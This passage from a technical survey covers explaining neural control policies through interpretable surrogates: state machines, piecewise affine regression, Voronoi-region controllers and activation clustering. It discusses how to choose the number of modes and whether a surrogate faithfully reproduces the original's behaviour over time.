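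On the other benchmarks, Rajabpour and colleagues got neural policies to generalize by changing the training. One benchmark was a car-racing simulator, where the competing programs switch between PID controllers without memory. The original neural drivers were faster on the tracks they had trained on but crashed on every new one. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the cause, so they halved the reward for it. Of the 13 neural drivers that then learned to complete the easier training track, 76% could also complete one new track and 69% another. All four that learned the harder track completed both of its test tracks. However, training succeeded in only 13 of 30 attempts on the easier track and four of 15 on the harder one, whereas the programs generalized in all three of their runs.

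The other benchmark was Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Earlier neural policies either saw the whole grid or had a recurrent memory, and did poorly on large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network only what the robot can sense nearby and the robot's last action. After training on grids of at most 12 by 12, the network had a perfect score on 100-by-100 grids in four of the five tasks. On the fifth, which involves collecting markers, it scored 0.04 out of 1.

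The last action is a simple kind of memory, and Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a decision tree with the last action as an extra input could also drive the car out of its parking space. Each mode of the car's policy has a different speed, so the last action identifies the mode exactly, and the tree and the state machine would express the same rule.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalize better on tasks that require a data structure such as a queue. In their demonstration, a search program wrote code that solved mazes of any size, while a recurrent network failed even on small ones. They had introduced the task as one where the agent senses only the cells around it, but the code could read the positions of the goal and all the walls, so the result is weak evidence about memory.

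### Hidden modes with transition probabilities

Abdulsamad and Peters fit a surrogate with memory to recordings of an existing controller. The recordings contain states s_t and actions a_t, but the mode z_t at each step is hidden. Their model has three parts:

a_t = K_z s_t + noise, with z = z_t

s_{t+1} = A_z s_t + B_z a_t + c_z + noise, with z = z_{t+1}

P(z_{t+1} = i | z_t = j, s_t, a_t) = e^(f_ij) / (e^(f_1j) + … + e^(f_Kj))

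The first line is the linear controller for each mode, and the second is the linear law of motion. The third is a softmax gate whose scores f_ij depend on the previous mode j and the current state and action.

To fit the model, one would ideally consider every possible sequence of modes. With five modes and 250 time steps, there are more than 10^174 of them. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them:

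1. Going forward through the recording, compute how probable each mode is at each step, given everything up to that step.
2. Going backward, compute how well each mode at that step accounts for everything that follows.
3. Multiply the two and rescale, which gives the probability of each mode given the whole recording.
4. Refit the controllers, laws of motion and transition scores with these probabilities as weights, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

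Neighbouring steps can help identify the mode when a single state-action pair is ambiguous. Suppose two controllers fit an action equally well, but the steps before and after it clearly belong to mode 1. If a mode continues with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1, staying in mode 1 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a brief visit to mode 2 has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The middle step therefore belongs to mode 1 with a probability of about 99%. An ordinary mixture of experts assigns a mode to each pair separately, so it does not favour long, unbroken phases in this way.

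These probabilities depend on future as well as past data. When the surrogate runs as a controller, it can use only the transition probabilities, so a phase that looks clear in the recording may be uncertain in operation.

Besides the neural policies, Abdulsamad and Peters copied a time-varying optimal controller for both the pendulum and the cart-pole. Such a controller can take different actions in the same state at different times, so the surrogate's memory may serve to track elapsed time. They report how often the copies completed their tasks, but not how closely the copies' actions matched the originals'.

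### State machines extracted from recurrent networks

Some neural policies are recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector h from one step to the next. At each step, the network turns the observation into features f_t, updates its memory to h_t = δ(f_t, h_{t−1}), and uses h_t to choose an action. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts such a network into a Moore machine, a state machine where the memory state alone determines the action.

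1. Run the network and record its features and memory vectors.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for each kind of vector. An autoencoder compresses a vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from it. Here each entry of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that features and memory have to pass through the codes. If the score falls, train the modified network to match the original's action probabilities.
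4. Run the modified network, give each code that occurs its own symbol, and tabulate which memory state follows each combination of memory state and observation.
5. Minimize the machine by merging memory states that respond alike and observations that have the same effect.

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that the method works the same way whether the network learned by reinforcement or by imitation. The length of the code limits how many memory states the machine can have. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses a code with three entries as an example, which allows at most 27 memory states. This version needs no code for the observations because they are already discrete.

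Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small artificial tasks where they knew the correct machine, and recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 cases. They then applied it to six Atari games, with four combinations of code lengths for each game.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
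| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so its actions do not depend on the screen. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a fixed loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. They used deterministic versions of the games, so a fixed sequence scores the same every time. The Freeway machine moves up at every step. The Pong machine has three states, one for each action, and the current observation alone determines which state comes next, so it does not use memory.

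In Breakout, the machine describes ordinary play well, but it lost points because it did not press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the game timed out. That situation is rare in the recordings, so the autoencoders reconstructed it badly.

Minimization also removes information that a reader might want. It merges two memory states if they lead to the same actions from then on, even when they arise for different reasons, such as waiting for a serve and waiting for a distant ball. The smaller machine behaves identically, but the merged state has two meanings. To interpret it, a reader has to go back to the larger machine and look at the situations in which each original state occurs.

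A related problem is that some combinations of memory state and observation never occurred in the recordings. Before minimization, one of the Pong machines had 373 memory states and 372 observation symbols, or 138,756 possible combinations. Koul and colleagues cite a 1959 minimization method designed for tables with gaps, which can merge two states when nothing in the recordings distinguishes them. If most observation symbols occurred in only one or two memory states, a rule without memory would fit the recordings almost automatically. The finding that the Pong network doesn't use its memory may therefore be partly due to the gaps in the table.

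### Programs as modes

In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), Lin, Lee and colleagues put a short program into each mode instead of a single formula. A program for the Karel robot might be "while the way ahead is clear, move; then turn left". Each program runs to its end, or for at most 200 actions, before the machine selects the next one. These modes are therefore closer to skills than to the one-step controllers elsewhere in this section, but a person can still read each program to see what it does.

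Lin and colleagues search for the programs one at a time. A candidate scores well if it earns reward, differs from the programs already chosen, and works well in random sequences with them. Once they have three or five programs, they use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses the next program based on the current grid and mode.

On five long tasks with a maximum score of about 1, the resulting policies averaged between 0.53 and 0.79. Choosing the next program at random gave at most 0.15, so much of the score depends on the transitions. When Lin and colleagues used single actions as modes instead of programs, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.60. They also made two tasks up to 16 times longer. On one of these, their policy lost much less of its score than the alternatives, but on the other an ordinary neural policy also lost only a little. That neural policy saw the whole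 grid, which is the kind of input that limited neural policies in the experiments by Rajabpour and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their policy is only partly interpretable, because a neural network decides which program runs next. They therefore apply Koul and colleagues' method to that network and draw the result as a state machine. For a task of planting and harvesting markers, the diagram has five programs and 31 observation symbols, O1 to O31. The programs are interpretable by design, but the diagram is a surrogate for the network.

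### What a diagram of phases adds

A state machine shows the order in which modes can follow one another, which a tree or a gate does not. A missing arrow means that a switch can't happen. In the car's policy, mode 2 leads only to mode 1, so the car never goes from reversing straight to straightening up. A reader can check this on the diagram without running the car.

Explaining why a transition happens is harder. In the diagrams by Lin and colleagues, an arrow labelled O17 means that some group of grids triggers the change, but readers would have to look at examples to guess what those grids have in common. Koul and colleagues leave the same question unanswered for Atari and call for new tools to answer it. Readers can plot the transition probabilities in Abdulsamad and Peters' model for a system with two state variables, such as the pendulum, but not easily for one with more.

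Only the machines by Inala and colleagues have conditions that a person can read as they stand, but these conditions don't include the reasons for their thresholds. For example, the car stops shuttling back and forth when x ≤ −1.13, presumably because its front corner then clears the car ahead. If that car were parked half a metre further out, the threshold would probably be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell this from the diagram.

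## Finding modes when their number and boundaries are unknown

Mixtures of experts and ICCTs need the number of controllers in advance. Someone explaining an unfamiliar policy has only a recording of states and actions. They have to find out how many modes there are, which states belong to each one, what each controller does and where the boundaries between modes are.

### The joint fitting problem

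Suppose the recording contains N pairs of a state s_i and an action a_i. For a fixed number of modes K, the usual aim is to minimize

(1/N) Σ (a_i − w_k·s_i − b_k)², where k = g(s_i),

over the weights and constants of all K controllers and over the switching condition g. This is piecewise affine regression. Most of the work on it comes from hybrid-system identification, a branch of control engineering where the data come from a physical system with several operating modes. The mathematics is the same for a policy.

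Fitting the controllers and boundaries requires assigning states to modes, but the best assignment depends on the controllers. Mixtures of experts have the same circular problem.

*On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification* (Lauer, 2018) points out that the problem is also ill-posed when the number of modes, K, is free, because the answer depends on how one trades accuracy against the number of modes. With d state variables, an affine controller has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so one could split the states into groups of d + 1 and fit every group exactly without explaining anything about the policy.

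### How hard the exact problem is

With one state variable and two modes, the exact solution is easy to find. The boundary must fall in one of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring states, so one can try each gap, fit a line on each side and keep the best split.

Lauer extends this to more variables. He takes g to be a hard linear gate, so the boundary between two modes is flat. One can shift and rotate a flat boundary until it passes through exactly d of the recorded states, without moving any other state to the opposite side. It is therefore enough to try every group of d states, together with the 2^d ways of dividing those d states between the two modes. With K modes there is a boundary for every pair, and the number of cases grows in proportion to

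N^(dK(K−1)/2).

For a fixed number of modes and variables, the method's running time is polynomial in N, whereas earlier exact methods could take exponential time. But the exponent contains d and K, so the method is practical only for very small problems. The cart-pole, with four state variables, 1,000 recorded states and two modes, requires about 660 billion pairs of fits. The half-cheetah, with 17 state variables, requires about 3 × 10⁴¹.

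The proof also assumes that no flat surface passes through more than d of the states. States drawn at random almost always satisfy this, but Lauer does not determine when the states along a trajectory do.

A much faster exact method is unlikely to exist. Lauer proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two modes, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve many problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. One of these is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. Lauer turns the list into a fitting problem with one state variable per number. Some data points force each controller to give every variable a weight of 1 or −1, which puts each number in one of two groups. Another data point can be fitted exactly only if the two groups have equal sums. A list of d numbers needs only 2d + 3 data points, so the difficulty comes from the number of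 variables and not from the amount of data.

### Alternating between assignment and fitting

Practical methods give up the guarantee of finding the best solution. The most common approach is to break the circle by guessing. Breschi and Mejari (2020), in *Shrinkage Strategies for Structure Selection and Identification of Piecewise Affine Models*, use a version with these steps:

1. Start with any assignment of the recorded states to K modes.
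2. Fit each controller to the states in its mode.
3. Fit flat boundaries that separate the modes as well as possible.
4. Reassign each state to the mode with the lowest cost. The cost is the squared error of that mode's controller plus ρ times a penalty for lying on the wrong side of the mode's boundaries.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no state changes mode.

Expectation-maximization follows the same pattern but shares each state out among the modes instead of assigning it to one.

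The procedure's result depends on its starting point. For the rail policy a = clip(−2x, −1, 1), with positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, two modes and a starting boundary at 0.25, the best line is −1.30x + 0.06 on the left and −0.52x − 0.59 on the right. Reassigning each state to the line that fits it better moves the boundary only to 0.242. If the recorded states are 0.02 apart, there may be none between 0.242 and 0.25, in which case no state changes mode and the procedure stops where it started.

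### Two modes for a policy that has three

The boundary barely moves because the error hardly depends on it. For a single line through the whole policy, the best slope is the average of x·a divided by the average of x², which is −0.4583/0.3333 = −1.375. The table compares this line with the best fits for several boundaries.

| Boundaries | Controllers, from left to right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
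| none | −1.375x | 0.0365 |
| 0 | −x + 0.25 and −x − 0.25 | 0.0208 |
| 0.25 | −1.30x + 0.06 and −0.52x − 0.59 | 0.0211 |
| 0.5 | −1.48x − 0.04 and −1 | 0.0247 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1, −2x and −1 | 0 |

The best two-mode fit has its boundary at 0, but moving the boundary to 0.25 raises the error by only about 1%. With 1,000 random states, the chance variation in the difference between these two errors is about three times as large as the difference itself. The recording therefore gives almost no information about where the boundary should be.

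Yet a reader would quote the boundary when explaining the policy. With the boundary at 0, the policy appears to treat both sides of the target alike, with a slope of −1 on each side and a jump at the target that matters once the surrogate runs in closed loop. With the boundary at 0.25, the policy appears to react strongly over most of the rail and weakly on the far right. Both descriptions are wrong, and both omit the most important fact, that the push reaches its limit half a unit from the target.

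With three modes, the data do determine the boundaries. The error is zero when the boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5, and moving the second to 0.4 raises it to 0.0004. The increase is small because the controllers −2x and −1 give the same action at x = 0.5 and nearly the same action nearby. In general, moving a correct boundary by a small distance δ adds an error proportional to δ³ if the policy is continuous, and proportional to δ if the policy jumps at the boundary, as it does for a controller that only pushes fully left or fully right. Boundaries are therefore much easier to locate in policies that switch abruptly.

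### Splitting until every region fits

Another strategy starts with one mode and divides it where the fit is poor. ORCAID grows its trees this way, and *Template-Based Piecewise Affine Regression* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2023) forms its regions this way. In the latter method, the user sets an error tolerance ε and a shape for the regions, such as axis-aligned boxes, and the algorithm finds the fewest regions needed to fit every data point within ε.

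1. Try to fit one affine function to all the points.
2. If this fails, find a small group of points that no single affine function can fit. A group of d + 2 points is always enough.
3. Shrink the box from each side in turn, just far enough to leave out at least one point of the group. This gives up to 2d smaller boxes, which may overlap.
4. Repeat the procedure on each smaller box. Stop when the boxes that fit include a set that covers all the points and no smaller set could do so.

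On the rail, the actions at positions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are −0.5, −1 and −1. Any line is off by at least 0.125 at one or more of these points, so for any smaller tolerance the three cannot belong to the same mode. The method can then discard every region that contains all three.

Berger and Sankaranarayanan tested the method on a simulated double pendulum with soft stops at its joints. Each joint can press against its left stop, its right stop, or neither, so the system has nine physical modes. From 250 samples of the two joint angles and the force on the lower joint, the method recovered roughly the correct three-by-three grid of regions in about 800 seconds.

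They compared this with switched affine regression, which fits a few affine functions so that each point lies close to at least one of them, without restricting where each function applies. An exact solver could handle at most 51 points within 1,000 seconds, and the resulting groups of points gave no usable boundaries. This can easily happen because any two affine functions of two variables agree along a line unless they are parallel. Points near that line fit both functions equally well, even if the line runs through the middle of a region where only one of them should apply. In a second example, a model of how the body uses glucose, switched regression took less than half a second but again gave groups that did not form regions.

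The pendulum is a favourable case because it has only two input variables, its true regions are boxes, and its nine modes exist in the physics. The glucose model has a smooth curve, and its number of regions depended on the tolerance, with one region at ε = 0.2 and two at ε = 0.1. Many neural policies are likely to resemble the glucose model more closely.

### Starting with too many modes

One can also begin with more modes than necessary and remove some, as ORCAID does when it merges leaves. Breschi and Mejari build the removal into the fitting. They start from the largest number of modes that the user would accept and run the alternating procedure with an extra penalty,

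ν · Σ (largest weight or constant in controller k, ignoring signs),

where the sum runs over all the modes. The penalty pushes all the numbers in an unnecessary controller towards zero together. After each run, the method drops the modes whose numbers are all close to zero. If there are none, it drops any mode that holds 1% of the data or less. When the number of modes stops changing, it refits the remaining ones without the penalty.

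Both rules can remove an important mode. A controller whose numbers are all near zero is a mode in which the policy does nothing, such as a driver coasting, and an explanation should include it. The 1% rule, like pruning by visit counts, can remove a rare emergency manoeuvre. Breschi and Mejari assume that every mode has a reasonable share of the data, which is easier to arrange in an experiment on a machine than in recordings of a policy that avoids emergencies.

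A simpler penalty adds a fixed amount λ for each mode, so the total to minimize is the error plus λK. On the rail, the lowest errors for one, two and three modes are 0.0365, 0.0208 and 0. Three modes give the lowest total when λ is below 0.0182, and one mode does when λ is above that. Two modes are never best, because the second mode lowers the error by less than the third does. Methods that add one mode at a time can therefore stop too early. If λ is 0.017, adding a second mode raises the total, so a method that looks only one step ahead stops at one mode, even though three would give a lower total.

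### Voronoi regions

In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) give each mode a linear controller and a centre, which is a point in the state space. The policy uses the mode whose centre is nearest to the current state. Each mode's region is therefore a Voronoi cell, the set of states closer to its centre than to any other.

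The method starts with one centre and repeatedly runs the original policy, training each controller on the states in its cell. At regular intervals, it follows a recorded run and tracks the average error since the run entered the current cell. When this average exceeds a threshold and the current state is far enough from the centre, that state becomes a new centre. Less often, the method merges neighbouring cells whose controllers have nearly the same weights. Towards the end, it keeps the cells fixed and trains only the controllers.

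Deproost and colleagues tested this on two tasks with two state variables each. In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a square to reach one corner and has to avoid a pit in the middle. The neural policy averaged a return of 16.6 and the surrogates 12.7. The medians were closer, at 17.0 and 15.4, because most of the loss came from the roughly 14% of runs that Deproost and colleagues class as outliers, where the return averaged −8. In many of these runs, the agent probably fell into the pit. The surrogate shown in the paper for this task has 13 regions.

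On Mountain Car, both averages were 93.5. The paper claims a higher median for the surrogates, but its table gives the same median and quartiles for both, so either the claim or the table is wrong. Either way, the difference is negligible. The printed surrogate's 32 regions are a more serious problem, because ORCAID described a policy for the same task with two rules.

### Using the critic to place new regions

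The second version, which Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) describe in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, adds regions where the critic gives the surrogate's actions a low value:

1. Record 100 episodes of the original policy and train one linear controller on all of them.
2. In each region, take the states that are further than a minimum distance from the centre.
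3. For each of these states, compute Q(s, a), where a is the action of the surrogate and Q is the original policy's critic. Keep the states with the lowest values, between 50% and 80% of them depending on the task.
4. Group these states into clusters of similar states, and make the middle of each cluster a new centre, up to a limit per region and per round.
5. Retrain all the controllers on their new regions and repeat from step 2.

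Deproost and colleagues ran this 20 times per task and compared it with a variant that places new centres at random. The table gives average returns and average numbers of regions.

| Task | Neural policy | Critic-driven | Random | Regions, critic-driven | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
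| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic-driven version needed between a third and just over half as many regions as random placement. It did about as well on the first three tasks and better on the walker, although there it still lost 28% of the neural policy's return. It is unclear how much of this is due to the critic, because the table does not compare the two variants at the same number of regions. Deproost and colleagues also did not test the obvious alternative of adding regions where the surrogate's action differs most from the original's, as their first method does.

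The critic's value alone may not be the right guide. Suppose that in one state the original action is worth 100 and the surrogate's action is worth 60, while in another the surrogate copies the original perfectly and both actions are worth 20. The method ranks the second state as the one in greater need of a new region. In SimpleGoal the agent earns reward for progress towards the goal, so a state close to the goal has less left to earn whatever the surrogate does there. The difference Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a), where π(s) is the original action and a is the surrogate's, would measure the loss directly. VIPER's weights also use a difference of values for this purpose.

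The small models are readable. One surrogate for Mountain Car has three regions. The positions of its centres differ far more than their velocities, so in practice the nearest-centre rule depends only on the position x:

- If x is below about −0.73, the force is −8.97x + 30.0v − 6.66.
- If x is between about −0.73 and −0.37, the force is −1.85x + 39.9v − 1.57.
- If x is above about −0.37, the force is 1.

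Around the bottom of the valley, the second controller pushes left when the car is at rest and right once the car is moving right fast enough. At x = −0.573, the force changes direction at a velocity of 0.013. The car therefore backs up the left slope and then accelerates to the right, and the same controller drives part of each movement. Beyond x = −0.37, the controller pushes right with full force.

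However, these conditions depend on the units. Position covers a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of 0.14, so velocity hardly affects the distances. If both were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the second and third centres would be 0.22 apart in position and 0.31 apart in velocity, and the boundary between them would depend more on velocity than on position. The three regions can also contain further modes, because the force cannot exceed 1. At x = −0.9 and v = 0, the first formula gives 1.41, so the force on the car is held at 1, just as the force on the object on the rail is held at its limit when the object is more than half a unit from its target.

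With many variables, the regions are much harder to read. The walker has 24 state variables and four motors, so each region needs 24 numbers for its centre and 100 for its controllers. The 117 regions together need about 14,500 numbers. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the boundaries are difficult to interpret, and in the first they recommend regions defined along the axes instead.

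### REALM: clustering the on-off patterns of a network

The methods above look only at what the policy does. REALM, by Cheng and colleagues, instead relies on the network's activation patterns, on the idea that states with similar patterns might have similar formulas. It has three stages:

1. Train a small network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network. This layer has 256 or 512 units, so there are far fewer patterns than in a deep network.
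2. Record which hidden units are on for each input, and cluster these lists of ones and zeros into K regimes. Differences in units that are on count for more than differences in units that are off.
3. Freeze the regimes and fit a linear expert in each. Separately, train a linear gate to predict the regime from the input, so that a reader can see which variables determine it.

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tabular and three image datasets. They did not test it on control tasks, so there is no evidence yet about how such a surrogate would behave in closed loop.

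In a preliminary test with artificial data, the target was a surface with a flat, tilted centre and four sloping sides, rather like the rail policy in two dimensions. With the number of regimes set to five, REALM placed the boundaries closer to the true ones than two related methods did.

On real data, REALM's regimes were more accurate than a single linear model but less accurate than the original network. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the linear model had a typical error of 203 rentals, REALM with 50 regimes 142, the small imitating network 90 and the original network 89. Nearly all of REALM's extra error compared with the original network therefore came from replacing the small network with regimes and linear experts.

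Cheng and colleagues changed the method in three ways to see what each part contributes. They first replaced each linear expert with a constant, such as the average outcome in its regime. This made predictions worse on all six datasets, and they conclude that the router is not responsible for the method's accuracy. The experiment shows that the linear experts matter, but dividing the inputs matters too, since it produced the improvement from 203 to 142 on the bicycle data.

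They then used the readable gate to choose the regime, and refitted the experts to match. The largest drop in accuracy was 1.6%, on a set of flower photographs, and accuracy rose slightly on the bicycle data and a set of Californian house prices. This version is more useful to a reader because both the choice of regime and the prediction are linear.

The house-price result also shows that good predictions are not evidence that the regimes reflect how the network works. The gate predicted the original regimes poorly, scoring 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the price predictions were slightly better when the gate assigned the regimes itself. Two rather different divisions of the data therefore worked about equally well, though only one came from the network's internal patterns.

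Similar patterns can also have different formulas. If the rail network had two extra units that switch on at x = 0 and cancel each other, the patterns on either side of 0 would differ in two units, while those on either side of −0.5 or 0.5 would differ in only one. Clustering the four patterns into three groups would therefore merge one of the outer modes with half of the middle mode and keep the boundary at 0, where the formula does not change. REALM's first stage may remove such units, since the small network learns only the original's output, but this is not guaranteed.

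In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the number of regimes from 5 to 200. More regimes always helped on the house price and forest type datasets. On the bicycle data, the error was lowest, at 135, with ten regimes and rose with more. Adding regimes lowered accuracy on two of the three image datasets and hardly changed it on the third, which contained handwritten digits.

They relate these results to a trade-off between detail and stability. Suppose a hard linear gate chooses the regime and random noise of size σ disturbs the input. Let m be the margin by which the winning score exceeds the next highest, and let no gate have a weight vector longer than B. They prove that the probability of a change of regime is at most

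exp(−½ (m/(2σB) − √(2 ln(K − 1)))²),

provided the expression inside the brackets is positive. Otherwise the bound is 1 and gives no information. Going from 5 regimes to 200 roughly doubles the margin that is necessary for the bound to say anything.

This only weakly supports the idea that finer divisions are less stable. The formula gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and it treats the regimes as known and the margin as fixed. The experiment measured how accuracy changed with K, not how often inputs changed regime, and accuracy can fall simply because each expert has less data to learn from.

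### Choosing the number of modes

Some methods replace the choice of K with another setting that affects the number of modes. In the critic-driven Voronoi method, this setting is the minimum distance. Deproost and colleagues obtained nine regions for SimpleGoal with a minimum distance of 0.3 and three with 0.6. Berger and Sankaranarayanan's tolerance has a similar effect, but it is easier to justify because it is the largest error the user accepts.

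A common way to choose K is to fit the model on part of the data and measure its error on the rest. With noisy data, this held-out error eventually rises as K grows, as it did for the bicycle rentals. Even for the rentals, the best K was uncertain, because the error at ten regimes varied by about 14 between runs, while the errors at ten and 50 regimes differed by only about 8.

A deterministic policy has no such noise. If it is smooth, like a = −tanh(2x), the held-out error keeps falling in proportion to 1/K⁴, so it cannot be used to tell when there are enough modes. Neighbouring steps of one run are also nearly identical, so the held-out part should consist of whole runs. If neither the fitted part nor the held-out part contains emergencies, the held-out error cannot be used to detect a missing emergency mode.

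Information criteria charge for each adjustable number in the model. A common one, BIC, selects the model with the lowest value of

N ln(mean squared error) + p ln N,

where p is the number of adjustable values. For the clipped policy this works very well, because the error falls to zero at three modes. For the smooth policy it fails. With a slope, a constant and a boundary for each mode, BIC would select about 190 modes from 1,000 recorded states and about 1,450 from 10,000. It assumes that the remaining error is random noise, whereas here it is the part of the curve that straight lines miss, and more data always justify more lines.

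The silhouette score measures how well separated a set of clusters is. For each state, let a be the average distance to the other states in its cluster and b the average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and it lies between −1 and 1. The critic-driven Voronoi method uses this score in step 4 to choose how many clusters to make. The method only considers two or more clusters, so it cannot conclude that one new region is enough.

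The score also doesn't take the actions into account. For evenly spread positions on the rail, the average score is 0.51 for the three true modes and 0.63 when the rail is cut in half at position 0, so the wrong division scores higher.

One can also repeat the whole procedure with new recordings and random starts, and check how often the same pairs of states end up in the same mode. Unlike the other criteria, this tests the boundaries themselves. Runs can produce the same number of modes with different boundaries. Over the 20 critic-driven runs on Lunar Lander, the number of regions varied by only about 4 around its average of 56, but the paper does not report whether the regions were in the same places. Even consistent boundaries don't prove that the modes are real, since a method can make the same mistake every time. For example, a procedure that takes the best single cut will cut the rail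 close to 0 on almost any large, evenly spread sample.

It therefore helps to check whether the boundaries stay in place when K changes, as one can when the tolerance changes. On the rail, the best boundary for two modes is at 0, and the best boundaries for three modes are at −0.5 and 0.5. With four modes, those two stay and the extra boundary can go anywhere without changing the error. Each K needs a fresh fit, because a method that only splits existing regions would keep its first cut at 0 however many modes it added.

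## What it means for the explanation to be faithful

If someone reduces a network to three modes and two switching conditions, whether that description is faithful depends on which of four claims they make about it.

| Claim | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same actions | In a given state, the surrogate acts as the original policy would | Share of states with the same action, or mean squared difference between the actions |
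| Same results | The surrogate does the task equally well | The surrogate's return divided by the original's |
| Same behaviour over time | The controlled system moves in the same way | Distance between the two paths, where each one settles, how often the action changes sign |
| Same reasons | The original's action depends on the variables in the rules, in the way the rules state | Change those variables and check whether the original responds as the rules predict |

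If a surrogate took the same action as the original policy in every state the system can reach, it would also get the same results and behave the same way over time. But measured agreement is an average over a sample of states, and it is rarely perfect. A surrogate with high agreement may therefore still get different results, and one with similar results may still behave differently over time.

### A close copy that never comes to rest

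The rail policy a = clip(−2x, −1, 1) shows how this happens. Suppose each action moves the object from x to

x′ = x + 0.2a.

Within half a unit of the target, the original policy outputs −2x, so x′ = x − 0.4x = 0.6x. The distance to the target shrinks by 40% per step and the object comes to rest.

The best single line for this policy is a = −1.375x, which gives x′ = 0.725x. The object approaches more slowly but also comes to rest. The best surrogate with two pieces outputs −x − 0.25 to the right of the target and −x + 0.25 to the left. On the right, this gives x′ = 0.8x − 0.05. Once the object is closer than 0.0625, the next step carries it past the target, and the other piece then sends it back. It settles into a cycle in which every step takes it from x to −x:

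0.8x − 0.05 = −x, so x = 0.05/1.8 ≈ 0.028.

From any starting point, the object ends up jumping between about 0.028 and −0.028 for ever.

The table compares the two surrogates over 100 steps from x = 0.5, with one point for every step that ends within 0.05 of the target.

| | Original | One line | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared action error, positions spread evenly | 0 | 0.0365 | 0.0208 |
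| Return | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| Largest distance from the original's path | 0 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| Distance from the target after 20 steps | 0.00002 | 0.0008 | 0.029 |
| Changes of sign in the force | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The two-piece surrogate has the lower action error, accounts for 97% of the variance in the original's actions, gets exactly the same return as the original, and stays closer to the original's path. Only the last two rows show that it behaves differently from the original. The largest gap between two paths usually occurs early, so a measure of behaviour over time has to include what happens in the long run.

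The jump at x = 0 causes the oscillation. A policy has to output 0 at the target to stay there, but this one outputs 0.25 or −0.25. Acting more often makes the oscillation smaller but faster. If the policy acts twice as often, so that x′ = x + 0.1a, the cycle shrinks to about ±0.013 and the force reverses twice as many times per second.

### Limit cycles and chattering in a distilled tree

Control engineers call a repeating path like this a limit cycle, and they call the rapid reversals of force chattering. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) measured both in a surrogate for a policy controlling an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart that takes any force between −3 and 3. The original policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The surrogate was a decision tree of depth 7 or less with a constant force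 at each leaf.

They added noise to the network's actions while recording them, so that the data included recoveries from near-failures. They also gave the tree an extra input, pole urgency, which is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. A test on this input is an oblique split on angle and angular velocity, so the tree can be shallower.

The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. Because the reward is one point per step, it earned the maximum return, as the network did. But the network held the pole almost still with a smoothly varying force, while the tree let it swing between two angles and reversed the force rapidly. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such rapid reversals could wear down and damage real hardware.

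The two angles probably arise because a constant force can't hold an unstable pole in place. The pole tips until it crosses a threshold, and the next leaf pushes it back. A surrogate can also chatter with linear leaves. The two-piece surrogate on the rail does so because its output jumps at the target.

Al-Tamari and Kadour give the size of the swing as about ±0.5 radians, but a run ends when the pole reaches 0.209, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. They also describe the bounded swing as mathematical proof of stability. Fifty successful runs are good evidence for similar starting positions, but a proof would have to cover every state the pole can reach.

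### Agreement on which states?

For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, fidelity is usually measured by the agreement rate F, the share of sampled states in which the original policy and its surrogate choose the same action. F depends on which states are sampled, and so does action error. On evenly spread positions, the two-piece surrogate has a lower action error than the single line. But the original policy spends most of its time near the target, where the squared error of the two-piece surrogate approaches 0.0625 and that of the single line approaches 0. The single line therefore has the lower error on the states the original policy visits over a long run.

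An early study of Atari games, *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021), shows how much the sample can matter. It fitted decision trees to neural policies for 13 games, using the positions and velocities of on-screen objects as inputs. It trained the trees on 25 runs that began with different numbers of idle steps, and tested them on five runs with longer idle periods. The trees agreed with the policies in 99.5% of states in Space Invaders and 99.0% in Seaquest.

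They then repeated the experiment with "sticky" actions, where the game ignores the new action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. Agreement on new runs fell to 65.3% and 72.6%. The trees' training data also included sticky runs, so the most likely reason for the drop is that the runs varied more. Part of the difference may come from the policies, because sticky actions tend to produce more general policies.
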